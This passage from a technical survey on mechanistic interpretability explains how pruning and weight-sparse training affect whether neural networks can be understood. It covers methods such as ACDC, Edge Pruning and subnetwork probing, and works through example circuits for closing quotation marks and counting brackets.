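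Magnitude pruning removes the 196 tiny weights, which makes this part of the network 98% sparse and hardly affects its accuracy. Both neurons still respond to both features, because the four large weights that mix the features remain. Removing any of these would increase the loss as long as later layers are set up to receive a sum and a difference.

Repeated pruning and retraining might find the version with one feature per neuron, which needs only two weights, if it continued until the network had fewer than four weights left. But people normally stop when accuracy falls, and at that point the units in a large network still have many connections. In a ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights left, a unit that started with 2,048 input channels would still have about 200 if the pruning were spread evenly. At the sparsity of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, which were trained under a sparsity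 limit, it would have about two. Retraining doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it minimizes the same loss as before.

### Pruning the part that people have to read

A network with few weights can still be hard to understand. One small classifier for handwritten digits has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 26,432 weights. After lottery ticket pruning removes all but 539 of the weights, the network still classifies 90.5% of test digits correctly, and it's possible to draw its whole calculation as a graph. But the graph has 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and it's hard to learn much from it.

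Leaving the first layer unpruned works better. Each neuron in that layer takes the pixels as input, so we can view all its weights as a small image. This network keeps 95% of its original weights and classifies 93.5% of the digits correctly, but the rest of its graph is small enough to follow by eye. For example, its output for "2" is constant, so it classifies an image as "2" only when the outputs for all the other digits are lower than that constant. The approach doesn't work well for convolutional networks because they apply each filter at many positions, so even a few weights produce a very large graph.

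Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did something similar at the other end of much larger networks. The final layer of a classifier adds up the features from the layer before it, with a different set of weights for each class. In ResNet-50 there are 2,048 features, so each class has 2,048 weights. Wong and colleagues left the rest of the network as it was and fitted a new final layer with an added penalty,

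λ × (½(1 − α) × the sum of the squared weights + α × the sum of their absolute values)

where α sets the balance between the two parts and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The second part is what makes weights exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the sum of absolute values by as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.99, whereas it hardly changes the sum of squares. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers with different values of λ and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

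On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate final layer. Wong and colleagues also tested the layer with only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and with only the other features.

| Final layer | All features | Top ten only | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
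| Ten types of place, dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten types of place, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

Studying the ten largest weights in a dense layer may be misleading. In the network that recognises places, the ten features with those weights are enough for full accuracy, but the network does nearly as well without them. In a sparse layer, the ten features with the largest weights account for most of what the network does. Making the layer sparse reduced accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet and about six on place recognition.

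Wong and colleagues then tested whether this helps people. They showed paid annotators pictures of five features that the final layer used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. The annotators had to choose which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. Over about 1,000 tasks for each kind of layer, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%.

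This is the clearest evidence in favour of sparsity among the studies of ordinary pruning, because it measures whether people can predict what the network will do. But the features are no clearer, since both layers draw on the same set. The sparse layer just uses fewer of them for each decision, and five features are about a quarter of a decision that depends on 20, but a tiny part of one that depends on 2,048. Everything before the final layer is still dense and unexplained.

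Even so, the sparse layer revealed a fault in a language model trained to detect toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained the model so that it would stop treating mentions of religions and nationalities as toxic. Wong and colleagues found that it now treated them as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to an insult lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed the model's label from toxic to non-toxic.

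### Clusters of neurons

Pruning might also help by dividing a network into parts that someone can study separately. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph in which the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 clusters, with strong connections kept inside clusters where possible. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its neurons' total connection strength that leads outside. If the connections of a cluster's neurons add up to 10 and 7 of that leads to other clusters, the share is 0.7. The n-cut is the sum of these shares, so dividing it by 12 gives the average share.

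A sparse graph is easier to divide than a dense one, so a fall in the n-cut after pruning doesn't show that the network has learned separate parts. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks for comparison. The pruned networks below had lost 90% of their weights. Dropout sets random neurons to zero during training.

| Network | Average share leading outside | After shuffling |
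|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, unpruned | 84% | 85% |
| Digits, fully connected, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Digits, fully connected, dropout and pruned | 70% | 77% |
| Digits, small convolutional, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG, pruned | 68% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG, dropout and pruned | 53% | 66% |

In the fully connected network, pruning lowered the share by about ten points for the trained weights and about eight for the shuffled weights, so most of the change comes from sparsity alone. The remaining difference is small but consistent. In the convolutional networks, pruning without dropout left the trained network harder to divide than its shuffled versions. Dropout therefore seems at least as important as pruning, and Filan and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for this.

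The clusters seem related to learning. Pruned networks trained on random images and labels, which they couldn't learn, were no easier to divide into clusters than their shuffled versions. When the task was to add two digits shown side by side, which lets a network process each half separately, the difference from the shuffled versions was larger than when both halves showed the same digit.

Even in the best of these networks, about half the connection strength leads out of the clusters, so nobody could study one cluster and ignore the rest. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems a better summary than its title. The clusters might still be useful as a first guess at which parts of a network do what. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization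 in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) measured how much a network's performance depends on a cluster and how consistently the cluster's neurons respond to the same features. They found groups that scored well on both measures.

### What pruning does to the features of language models

Recent studies of language models mostly test whether explanations of the dense model still apply after it is pruned without retraining. Gupte and colleagues took sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on four dense models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models with half the weights removed. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning only slightly lowered the score on one common test, from 0.989 to 0.964, where 1 is perfect. The test measures how well the model's output holds up when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

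An intervention test gave a very different result. It removes the features associated with one class of text and checks whether the model gets worse at recognising that class and no other. The score fell from 0.042 to 0.009 with magnitude pruning, but only to 0.030 with Wanda and 0.026 with SparseGPT. Anyone relying on the reconstruction score would conclude that the features still worked after magnitude pruning, when most of their specific effect had gone. The results support the idea that pruning does more damage when it ignores activations, but they don't fully match Gupte and colleagues' theory. It predicts that SparseGPT should do best, but Wanda did best on most of their measures for this model.

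For *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on three models before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if its vector and a vector from the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3.2 1B with half the weights removed, 71% of features survived Wanda and 51% survived magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% removed, 67% survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning, even though the version pruned with Wanda was much worse at predicting text.

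Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survived pruning better than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. They suggest that pruning destroys generic features and keeps specialised ones.

The high survival could instead come largely from the autoencoders' starting weights, which seem to be the same in the comparisons between dense and pruned models. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting weights shared under 4% of their features by this measure. Shared starting weights could also explain the advantage of rare features. Training adjusts a feature's vector only when the feature is active, so a rare feature's vector may stay closer to the starting point that both autoencoders share. Comparing the dense and pruned models using autoencoders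 with different starting weights would help settle this.

They also found that surviving features had no more influence on the model's output than the others. But the test removed a feature and also replaced the model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction. The output changed by almost the same amount in both groups (0.695 and 0.696 in the dense Gemma 3). Most of that change probably came from the reconstruction, so the test may have been unable to detect a difference.

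Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used structured pruning on GPT-2 and checked the known circuit of 26 attention heads for the task about Mary and John. Before pruning, the model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. After they removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest incoming weights, it preferred it only 17.7% of the time, although all 26 heads were still there. The heads that copy a name to the output now copied the wrong one. One of them gave 60% of its attention to the wrong name and 12% to the right one.

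Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor guide to this damage. This model's perplexity was 75, compared with 140 for a model with 30% of its attention heads removed at random. Yet the model with fewer heads did better on the names, at 36.4%. Anyone who tested this task would notice accuracy falling from 94.8% to 17.7%, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that accuracy tests would miss the problem too.

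Their explanation of the reversal is less convincing. They say pruning removed the largest neurons, which the heads need to find the right name, but their method removes the smallest. Removing neurons at random also made the model prefer the wrong name more than half the time, so the heads may depend on many neurons no one had counted as part of the circuit.

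## Cutting a network down to the circuit for one task

Ordinary pruning has to preserve everything a network can do, so a unit in a large network still has hundreds of connections afterwards. Pruning can remove far more if it only has to preserve one narrow behaviour, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. Researchers therefore also use pruning to search for the smallest part of a network that still produces a given behaviour, keeping the weights frozen. They treat the result as a claim about which parts of the original network produce that behaviour, not as a smaller network to use.

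*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps researchers had followed to find circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour, decided how finely to divide the network, and then disabled one part after another to see which parts the behaviour depended on. Automated searches take over only the last step. The user still makes the earlier choices, which can change the circuit considerably.

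### The task and its contrast examples

A suitable task is narrow and has a clear right answer. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks about Python code, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model must follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

Many searches also need contrast examples, which resemble the task's examples but either lack the information that determines the answer or indicate a different answer. In the names task, GPT-2 small has to work out whom John gave a drink to. A contrast example is the same sentence with the names Alice, Bob and Charlie. Because no name appears twice, the sentence gives no reason to choose one name over another.

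The user also has to choose a measure for comparing the circuit with the full model. One option is the margin between the raw scores for the right and wrong names. GPT-2 small's average margin on the names task is 4.11, but Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with margins above 15. Those circuits do the task differently from the model they are supposed to explain. Conmy and colleagues therefore prefer the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, which penalizes differences in either direction.

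### The unit to remove

Searching over larger units is faster but leaves more to explain afterwards. An attention head uses queries and keys to decide which tokens to read, and values to decide what to copy from them. When Conmy and colleagues treated each head as one unit, a search on the names task took 8 minutes on one GPU. Treating queries, keys and values separately gives GPT-2 small 32,923 edges, and some of those searches took several hours. Even these edges are coarse, because each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so an edge from one head to another head's queries represents a 64 × 64 grid of numbers.

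The user can remove either nodes or edges. Removing a node cuts every edge attached to it, while removing individual edges can show that one head feeds a second head but not a third. A network has far more edges than nodes, so searching over edges usually takes more time or memory.

### The value that takes its place

Later layers take a value from every unit, so removing a unit means replacing its activation, usually with zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on the contrast example. The choice of replacement can greatly change how important a unit appears. For example, suppose a prompt contains a string that opened with a single quotation mark, and its contrast example has a double one. One neuron detects that a string is open, and another records the type of mark.

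| Neuron | On the prompt | After zero ablation | After average ablation | After contrast ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open string | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Type of mark | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −2 |

Contrast ablation doesn't change the first neuron, so the search will discard that neuron even if the model can't close a string without it. This ablation is the harshest test for the second neuron, because the replacement value points to the wrong quotation mark.

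The argument for contrast values is that the unit produces them on plausible text, whereas zero may be far from anything it normally produces, and an average may be a value it rarely takes. No choice works best on every task. On a task about completing Python documentation, Conmy and colleagues found a circuit of 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67 using contrast values. With zeros, the same search returned 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35. But on two tiny transformers built from known programs, using zeros recovered the true circuits perfectly, while using contrast values worked poorly.

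Gao and colleagues use each node's average over the training data. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with contrast values, but the circuits were unsatisfying because they left out parts like the first neuron above. They concede that averages can put the model in unusual states, but argue that such states should harm performance much more often than they help, so the error would mostly make circuits look too large.

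### The loss to accept

Accepting a worse match to the full model nearly always allows a smaller circuit, so a circuit's size means little unless the loss is reported with it. Conmy and colleagues studied the documentation task in a small model with 1,377 edges. One threshold gave a circuit with 258 edges and a KL divergence of 0.33, and another gave one with 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2.

Gao and colleagues therefore compare circuit sizes at a fixed task loss of 0.15, which is what a model would score if it always gave the right token a probability of 86%. For each of the 20 tasks, they search for the smallest circuit with that loss and count its edges. They then take the geometric mean of the counts, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate the result. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.

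This is a more useful measure than size alone, but a search can only show that a circuit of a given size exists, and it may have missed a smaller one. If the search works better on one model than on another, the comparison will favour the first model for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues propose, works backwards through the network:

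1. Start with every edge in place, at the output node.
2. Take one edge into the node and replace what it carries with the contrast value.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing all the edges into the node, move to the next node towards the input.

On the greater-than task with GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the names task, a τ of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine attention heads, all from the 26 in the known circuit. Lowering τ to about 0.004 gave a circuit with 443 edges and some heads outside the known circuit.

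ACDC is easy to understand, but it never reconsiders a removal. If two edges carry the same information, it can remove whichever it tests first because the other still carries that information, and the remaining edge then looks indispensable. The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so small losses can accumulate. A thousand removals that each add 0.0005 raise the divergence by 0.5, more than the 0.44 that Conmy and colleagues measured for the names circuit found by hand.

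### Learning a mask over weights or edges

The alternative is to give every unit an adjustable gate and train all the gates together. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this to test whether the 2018 language model BERT had learned grammar, and they called their method subnetwork probing. Each gate can control a single weight, a neuron or a whole weight matrix, and closing it sets those weights to zero.

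A gate that is only ever open or closed has no useful gradient, so Cao and colleagues make it random. For each gate, they draw a number *U* between 0 and 1 and compute

*S* = sigmoid((log(*U* / (1 − *U*)) + θ) / β)

where sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β controls how sharp the result is, and θ is the number that training adjusts. They stretch *S* to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cut off whatever falls outside 0 to 1. An *S* of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, an *S* of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and an *S* of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. The gate can therefore be exactly open or closed, but it still changes smoothly with θ in between. The loss is the task loss plus λ times the average probability that a gate isn't fully closed. At the end, each gate gets rounded to 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses essentially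 the same loss and rounding.

On a test of identifying grammatical relations between words, the subnetworks scored 86.9%, compared with 76.7% for a small classifier trained on BERT's activations. Even 72 gates, one for each large weight matrix, were enough for high accuracy. But masks can also create an ability, since subnetworks of a copy of BERT with entirely random weights still labelled 71.5% of words with the right part of speech. Some of this accuracy comes from the output layer, which Cao and colleagues trained along with the gates, but choosing which random weights to keep is also a form of learning.

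Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to find circuits. They masked activations, trained the gates to match the full model's output, and filled closed gates with contrast values. A single run trains every gate but produces only one circuit for the chosen λ, so they repeated it at 32 values of λ to measure the tradeoff between circuit size and loss. On three language tasks, ACDC's circuits agreed somewhat better with those found by hand than the adapted method's did.

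Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the random gates on edges. If *y* is what an edge normally carries and *ỹ* is its value on the contrast example, a gate *z* passes on

*zy* + (1 − *z*)*ỹ*

Each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. An ordinary residual stream holds only the sum of those outputs, so the method has to store each one separately, which takes a lot of memory. Bhaskar and colleagues choose a target for the share of edges to remove and raise it during training. The penalty per edge adapts to meet the target instead of staying fixed. With gates on edges alone, the search got stuck with too many edges, so they also gave each node a gate that can close all its outgoing edges at once.

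"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching on 30 templates of the names task, using one H100 GPU. Each circuit kept roughly 1,100 of GPT-2 small's edges and left out about 96.6%.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
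| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit of this size. ACDC did much better when every sentence followed one template, which is how Conmy and colleagues had tested it. Edge Pruning also matched one ACDC circuit while using 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues were testing their own method, Edge Pruning, against the others, but they scored all the methods on separate test examples, which earlier work had not done.

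Gradient training also makes it feasible to find circuits in larger models. ACDC tests edges one by one, and CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.87 million edges. Scaling up ACDC's 5.2 hours on GPT-2 small by the number of edges and the size of the model gives more than seven years on one GPU. Edge Pruning took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs to find each circuit for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True".

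| CodeLlama-13B | Edges | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 1,464 | 87.3% | 89.3% |

The circuits have nearly the same accuracy as the full model, but each gave a different answer from it in about one case in ten. Comparing accuracies therefore understates the difference, which matters when using a circuit to explain the model's own mistakes.

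### A step-function gate for every node

The search of Gao and colleagues works on nodes and uses gates that are always fully open or fully closed. Each node is a single neuron or channel, and its gate has one parameter τ (unrelated to ACDC's threshold), which stays between −1 and 1. If *x* is the node's activation and *m* its average over the training data, the node passes on

*m* + *g*(*x* − *m*), where *g* = 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise

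The same gate applies to every prompt and token, so a node can't belong to the circuit for some inputs and not others.

The step from 0 to 1 is flat on both sides, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training could never change τ. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the step as a sigmoid when they calculate gradients. At their initial tuning setting, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and about 0.20 at either end of τ's range, so a closed gate still receives a gradient and can reopen if the circuit needs the node. They use the real step to calculate the output, so training never relies on half-open gates that rounding would later change.

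Training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each node in the circuit. For example, the choice might be between a circuit of 12 nodes with a task loss of 0.14 and one of 40 nodes with a task loss of 0.05.

| Circuit | Task loss | Total with a penalty of 0.005 per node | Total with a penalty of 0.001 per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nodes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.152 |
| 40 nodes | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

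The 12-node circuit scores better under the larger penalty, and the 40-node circuit scores better under the smaller one. They score equally at a penalty of about 0.0032 per node, where the total penalty on the 28 extra nodes equals the 0.09 of loss that they save. Both circuits meet the target of 0.15, so the 12-node circuit is better on Gao and colleagues' measure, but a search with a penalty of 0.001 would choose the 40-node circuit instead.

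After training, they adjust the number of nodes until the loss exactly matches the target. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores because pruned models are often overconfident or underconfident, but they say they aren't sure this is justified in general.

The right penalty, learning rate and starting values vary, so an automatic tuner runs the search 256 times for each combination of model and task, or 5,120 times to measure one model on all 20 tasks. Early runs usually gave poor circuits, and later ones were much better. Gao and colleagues also tried random gates like those of Cao and colleagues, but couldn't get smaller circuits with them.

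### Why circuits in dense models were hard to read

Even the best searches tend to return circuits too large for a person to follow when the model is dense. The hand-found names circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, though its task is simple. Bhaskar and colleagues explained only a small region of their CodeLlama circuits, where one head reads the value before an "and" or "or" and a later head picks up the result at the value after it. They describe the rest as an open problem.

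Cutting further makes the diagram readable, but the circuit then performs poorly. Bhaskar and colleagues drew one circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" that kept 0.21% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 70. It picked the right pronoun 55% of the time. The circuits that worked well had too many edges to fit in a figure.

Dividing a dense model more finely doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues say that subnetwork probing produces circuits too large to interpret directly. They note that even circuits built from sparse autoencoder features can need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

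The number of edges grows quickly when a concept is spread over many densely connected units. If a circuit keeps 100 channels and 100 neurons that read from them, a dense network has 10,000 edges between them. A network where one weight in a thousand is nonzero would have about ten, if the connections inside the circuit were no denser than elsewhere. Sparse networks would therefore have fewer edges even if their circuits contained just as many nodes. This is a real advantage, because a reader has fewer weights to examine, but it doesn't show that the individual nodes are any clearer.

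### Leftover nodes, unstable circuits and narrow contrasts

The searches often leave in nodes that do almost nothing. Gao and colleagues had to delete some by hand, as part of roughly a day's work on each circuit they interpreted. A leftover node is easy to spot because removing it hardly changes the task loss. It is safest to delete these nodes one at a time and measure the loss again after each deletion, because if two nodes duplicate each other, each will look useless while the other is present.

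Searches can also leave out parts that matter. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, and ACDC never found them when it maximized the margin between the names. When it used KL divergence instead, it found them only at very low thresholds. A circuit that does the task better than the whole model, as happened with some of the noise masks for images, may be missing such parts.

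Small changes in settings can lead to a different circuit. When Conmy and colleagues switched ACDC from KL divergence to the task's own score, its agreement with the hand-found greater-than circuit fell from 0.85 to 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds and got circuits of very similar size and accuracy, but a typical pair shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either. If two circuits of equal size overlap by 60%, a quarter of the edges in each are missing from the other. Some of those edges are probably interchangeable, so someone who studies a single run may mistake an edge included by chance for a necessary one.

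Even the rule for breaking ties can affect how similar two circuits appear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in simple logic proofs, and compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each. The two sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but much less when the choice was random. A researcher who used only the fixed rule might have concluded that the two models share a mechanism.

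Finally, a circuit can fit the contrast examples instead of the task. In the task about sets and strings, Gao and colleagues gave each pair of prompts a new variable name but used the same name within the pair. The part of the model that copies the name forward has the same values on both prompts, so contrast ablation doesn't change them and the search leaves that part out. Conmy and colleagues had the same problem with transformers built from known programs. ACDC missed every component that depended only on token position until they randomized the positions in the contrast examples as well. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages exposes this fault, because a discarded part then no longer has the right value and the loss jumps.

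## Training a network that has few weights

Circuits in a dense model tend to have thousands of edges because almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Gao and colleagues (November 2025, presented at ICML 2026) addressed this by training transformers that had to end up with very few nonzero weights, then using their mask method to find circuits. A person can explain every weight in the simplest of these circuits. But the models are small, and they take far more compute to train than equally capable dense models.

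### An earlier method that shortened connections

Other researchers had already tried to train networks whose structure people could see. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, proposed brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space, such as a point on a flat sheet. The loss includes a penalty for each connection that grows with both the size of its weight and its length. For example, a weight of 0.5 between neurons three units apart might add as much to the loss as a weight of 1.5 between neurons one unit apart. Training removes connections that don't help the network enough to justify their penalty, and neurons that work together tend to end up close to each other.

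Gradient training can't move a neuron, so the method also swaps neurons when this shortens their connections. Each neuron takes its weights with it, so the swap doesn't change what the network computes. The method was meant to let people pick out modules by looking at a drawing of the network. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later used the method with automated circuit searches.

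With a penalty like this, the designer can't choose how many connections remain, because any weight can stay nonzero if it is useful enough. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. Gao and colleagues instead set the number of nonzero weights directly.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues start with a dense transformer similar to GPT-2 and repeat two operations throughout training:

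1. Update all the weights, including those at zero, with AdamW, a standard optimizer.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.

Every matrix keeps the same share of its weights. Suppose a tiny matrix has five weights and may keep three.

| Before the step | After the update | After removing the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
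| −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

The training step sets the weight of 0.02 to zero and keeps one that was previously zero. Unlike in ordinary pruning, a connection can return at any step if its update makes its weight larger than the smallest weight kept.

The share of weights allowed to be nonzero falls linearly from 100% to the target over the first half of training, then stays there while the model continues to learn. The largest and sparsest models did better when this decrease took up 80% of training. Sparser models also need larger steps, so Gao and colleagues multiply the learning rate by 1/√L0. A model with a hundredth as many nonzero weights therefore takes steps ten times as large. Without this adjustment, starting from a dense model brought no benefit.

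Some neurons would lose all their connections under this rule, so each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues aren't sure they would do this again. The minimum made the models predict text slightly worse and had no clear effect on interpretability. It may also keep irrelevant neurons alive, which would make randomly chosen nodes look less clear.

They also tried learning which weights to keep, using random gates like those in subnetwork probing. On a small language task, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than the simple rule at every level of sparsity.

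### Other choices that make the models easier to read

The models limit activations too, although much less strictly. At each place where a circuit could have a node, the model keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This limit applies to what layers read from and write to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse. As Gao and colleagues removed more weights, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose, a sign that its activations were becoming sparser.

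Layer normalisation can turn a zero into a nonzero number, as it did with SoLU. Gao and colleagues therefore use a version that only divides the activations by their typical size, so zeros stay zero.

They also add a dense table that scores, for every pair of tokens, how likely the second is to follow the first. With 2,048 possible tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to understand, and the few weights in the rest of the model don't have to store common pairs. The attention heads are unusually small, with 16 dimensions each, because this seemed to give them clearer meanings.

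The training text is Python code written by two OpenAI language models. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion come from code that is deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped this would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but they didn't test how much it helped. So it's unclear how much of the readability comes from sparse weights rather than simple code.

### Circuits 16 times smaller

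The main experiment compares a sparse model with a dense model that predicts Python code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each of their 20 tasks. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, whether the circuits had to do the tasks very well or only moderately well.

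They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the nodes in the circuit, and the model did much worse on the task. The circuits are therefore sufficient for the tasks, and the model needs them. It is harder to establish whether the circuits work the same way inside the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results but doubts that the circuits do.

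Having fewer edges doesn't necessarily make a circuit's nodes easier to understand, and the circuits are still large. In a plot comparing sparse models of different widths, the average circuit has between about 500 and 4,000 edges. The much smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues explain in detail come from tasks chosen because they looked simple.

Circuit size and predictive ability don't always pull against each other.

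| Change to the model | Prediction of text | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

A larger total number of weights helps even though the extra weights are all zero, because the nonzero ones can go in more places, and their positions are a kind of learned information. Choosing 1 million connections out of 10 million takes about 4.7 million bits, while choosing 1 million out of a billion takes about 11.4 million bits. Each neuron also has fewer connections in the larger model, so there is less need for one neuron to serve several functions.

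Gao and colleagues also measured interpretability by testing whether each node in a circuit could work with only two possible values, because a node that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. This often worked, although the results were noisy. It tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models had larger circuits. The reason may be that a model with very few connections has to send more information through each of them.

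### How the model closes a string

In the simplest task, the prompt contains a string that opens with `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with the same type of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into its starting vector, records a double opening mark in one channel of the residual stream and a single one in another.
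2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for both marks. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each writes to a channel of its own.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector's channel as its key (where to read) and the classifier's channel as its value (what to copy).
4. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark, copies its type and writes it to a final channel. A positive number there makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

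Suppose the attention score is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of the attention, so the head copies the mark's type almost perfectly and the text of the string has almost no effect on the head's output.

The totals fit the following count, in which the head's query has no edges because it is a constant.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading in |
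|---|---|---|
| Channels that the MLP layer reads | 2 | – |
| Quote detector and type classifier | 2 | 4 |
| Channels that the MLP layer writes to | 2 | 2 |
| Channels that the attention head reads | 2 | – |
| Query, key and value | 3 | 2 |
| Channel that the head writes to | 1 | 1 |

The two neurons compute something like the sum and the difference of the two marks, the same mixture that made the neurons for features A and B polysemantic. The mixture is useful here because the head needs one signal that is the same for both marks and another that distinguishes them. Sparse training still allows mixtures, but each one uses some of the model's few weights, so those that remain are more likely to serve a purpose.

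Gao and colleagues also checked that treating the query as a constant is a fair simplification. Across all their Python text, holding it constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for a zero ablation.

Gao and colleagues are confident in this explanation for the prompts in the task, but it doesn't cover everything the model does with strings. Under this explanation, the head would give every opening mark in the prompt the same attention, so two earlier strings with different marks would tend to cancel out. On ordinary code, however, the head's output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. Something outside the circuit probably helps produce this pattern. The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges, and the circuit uses only nine of them. But a person could go through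 all 41, and Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets, and how the count goes wrong

A harder task is to decide whether a Python list should end with `]` or, if it is inside another list, with `]]`. One attention head gives nearly equal attention to every token and picks up a signal from each opening bracket, so its output is roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. If this ratio is above a threshold, a second head makes the model predict `]]`.

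Dividing by the number of tokens is a strange way to count, and it should fail predictably. The following example uses made-up figures and a threshold of 0.07.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |

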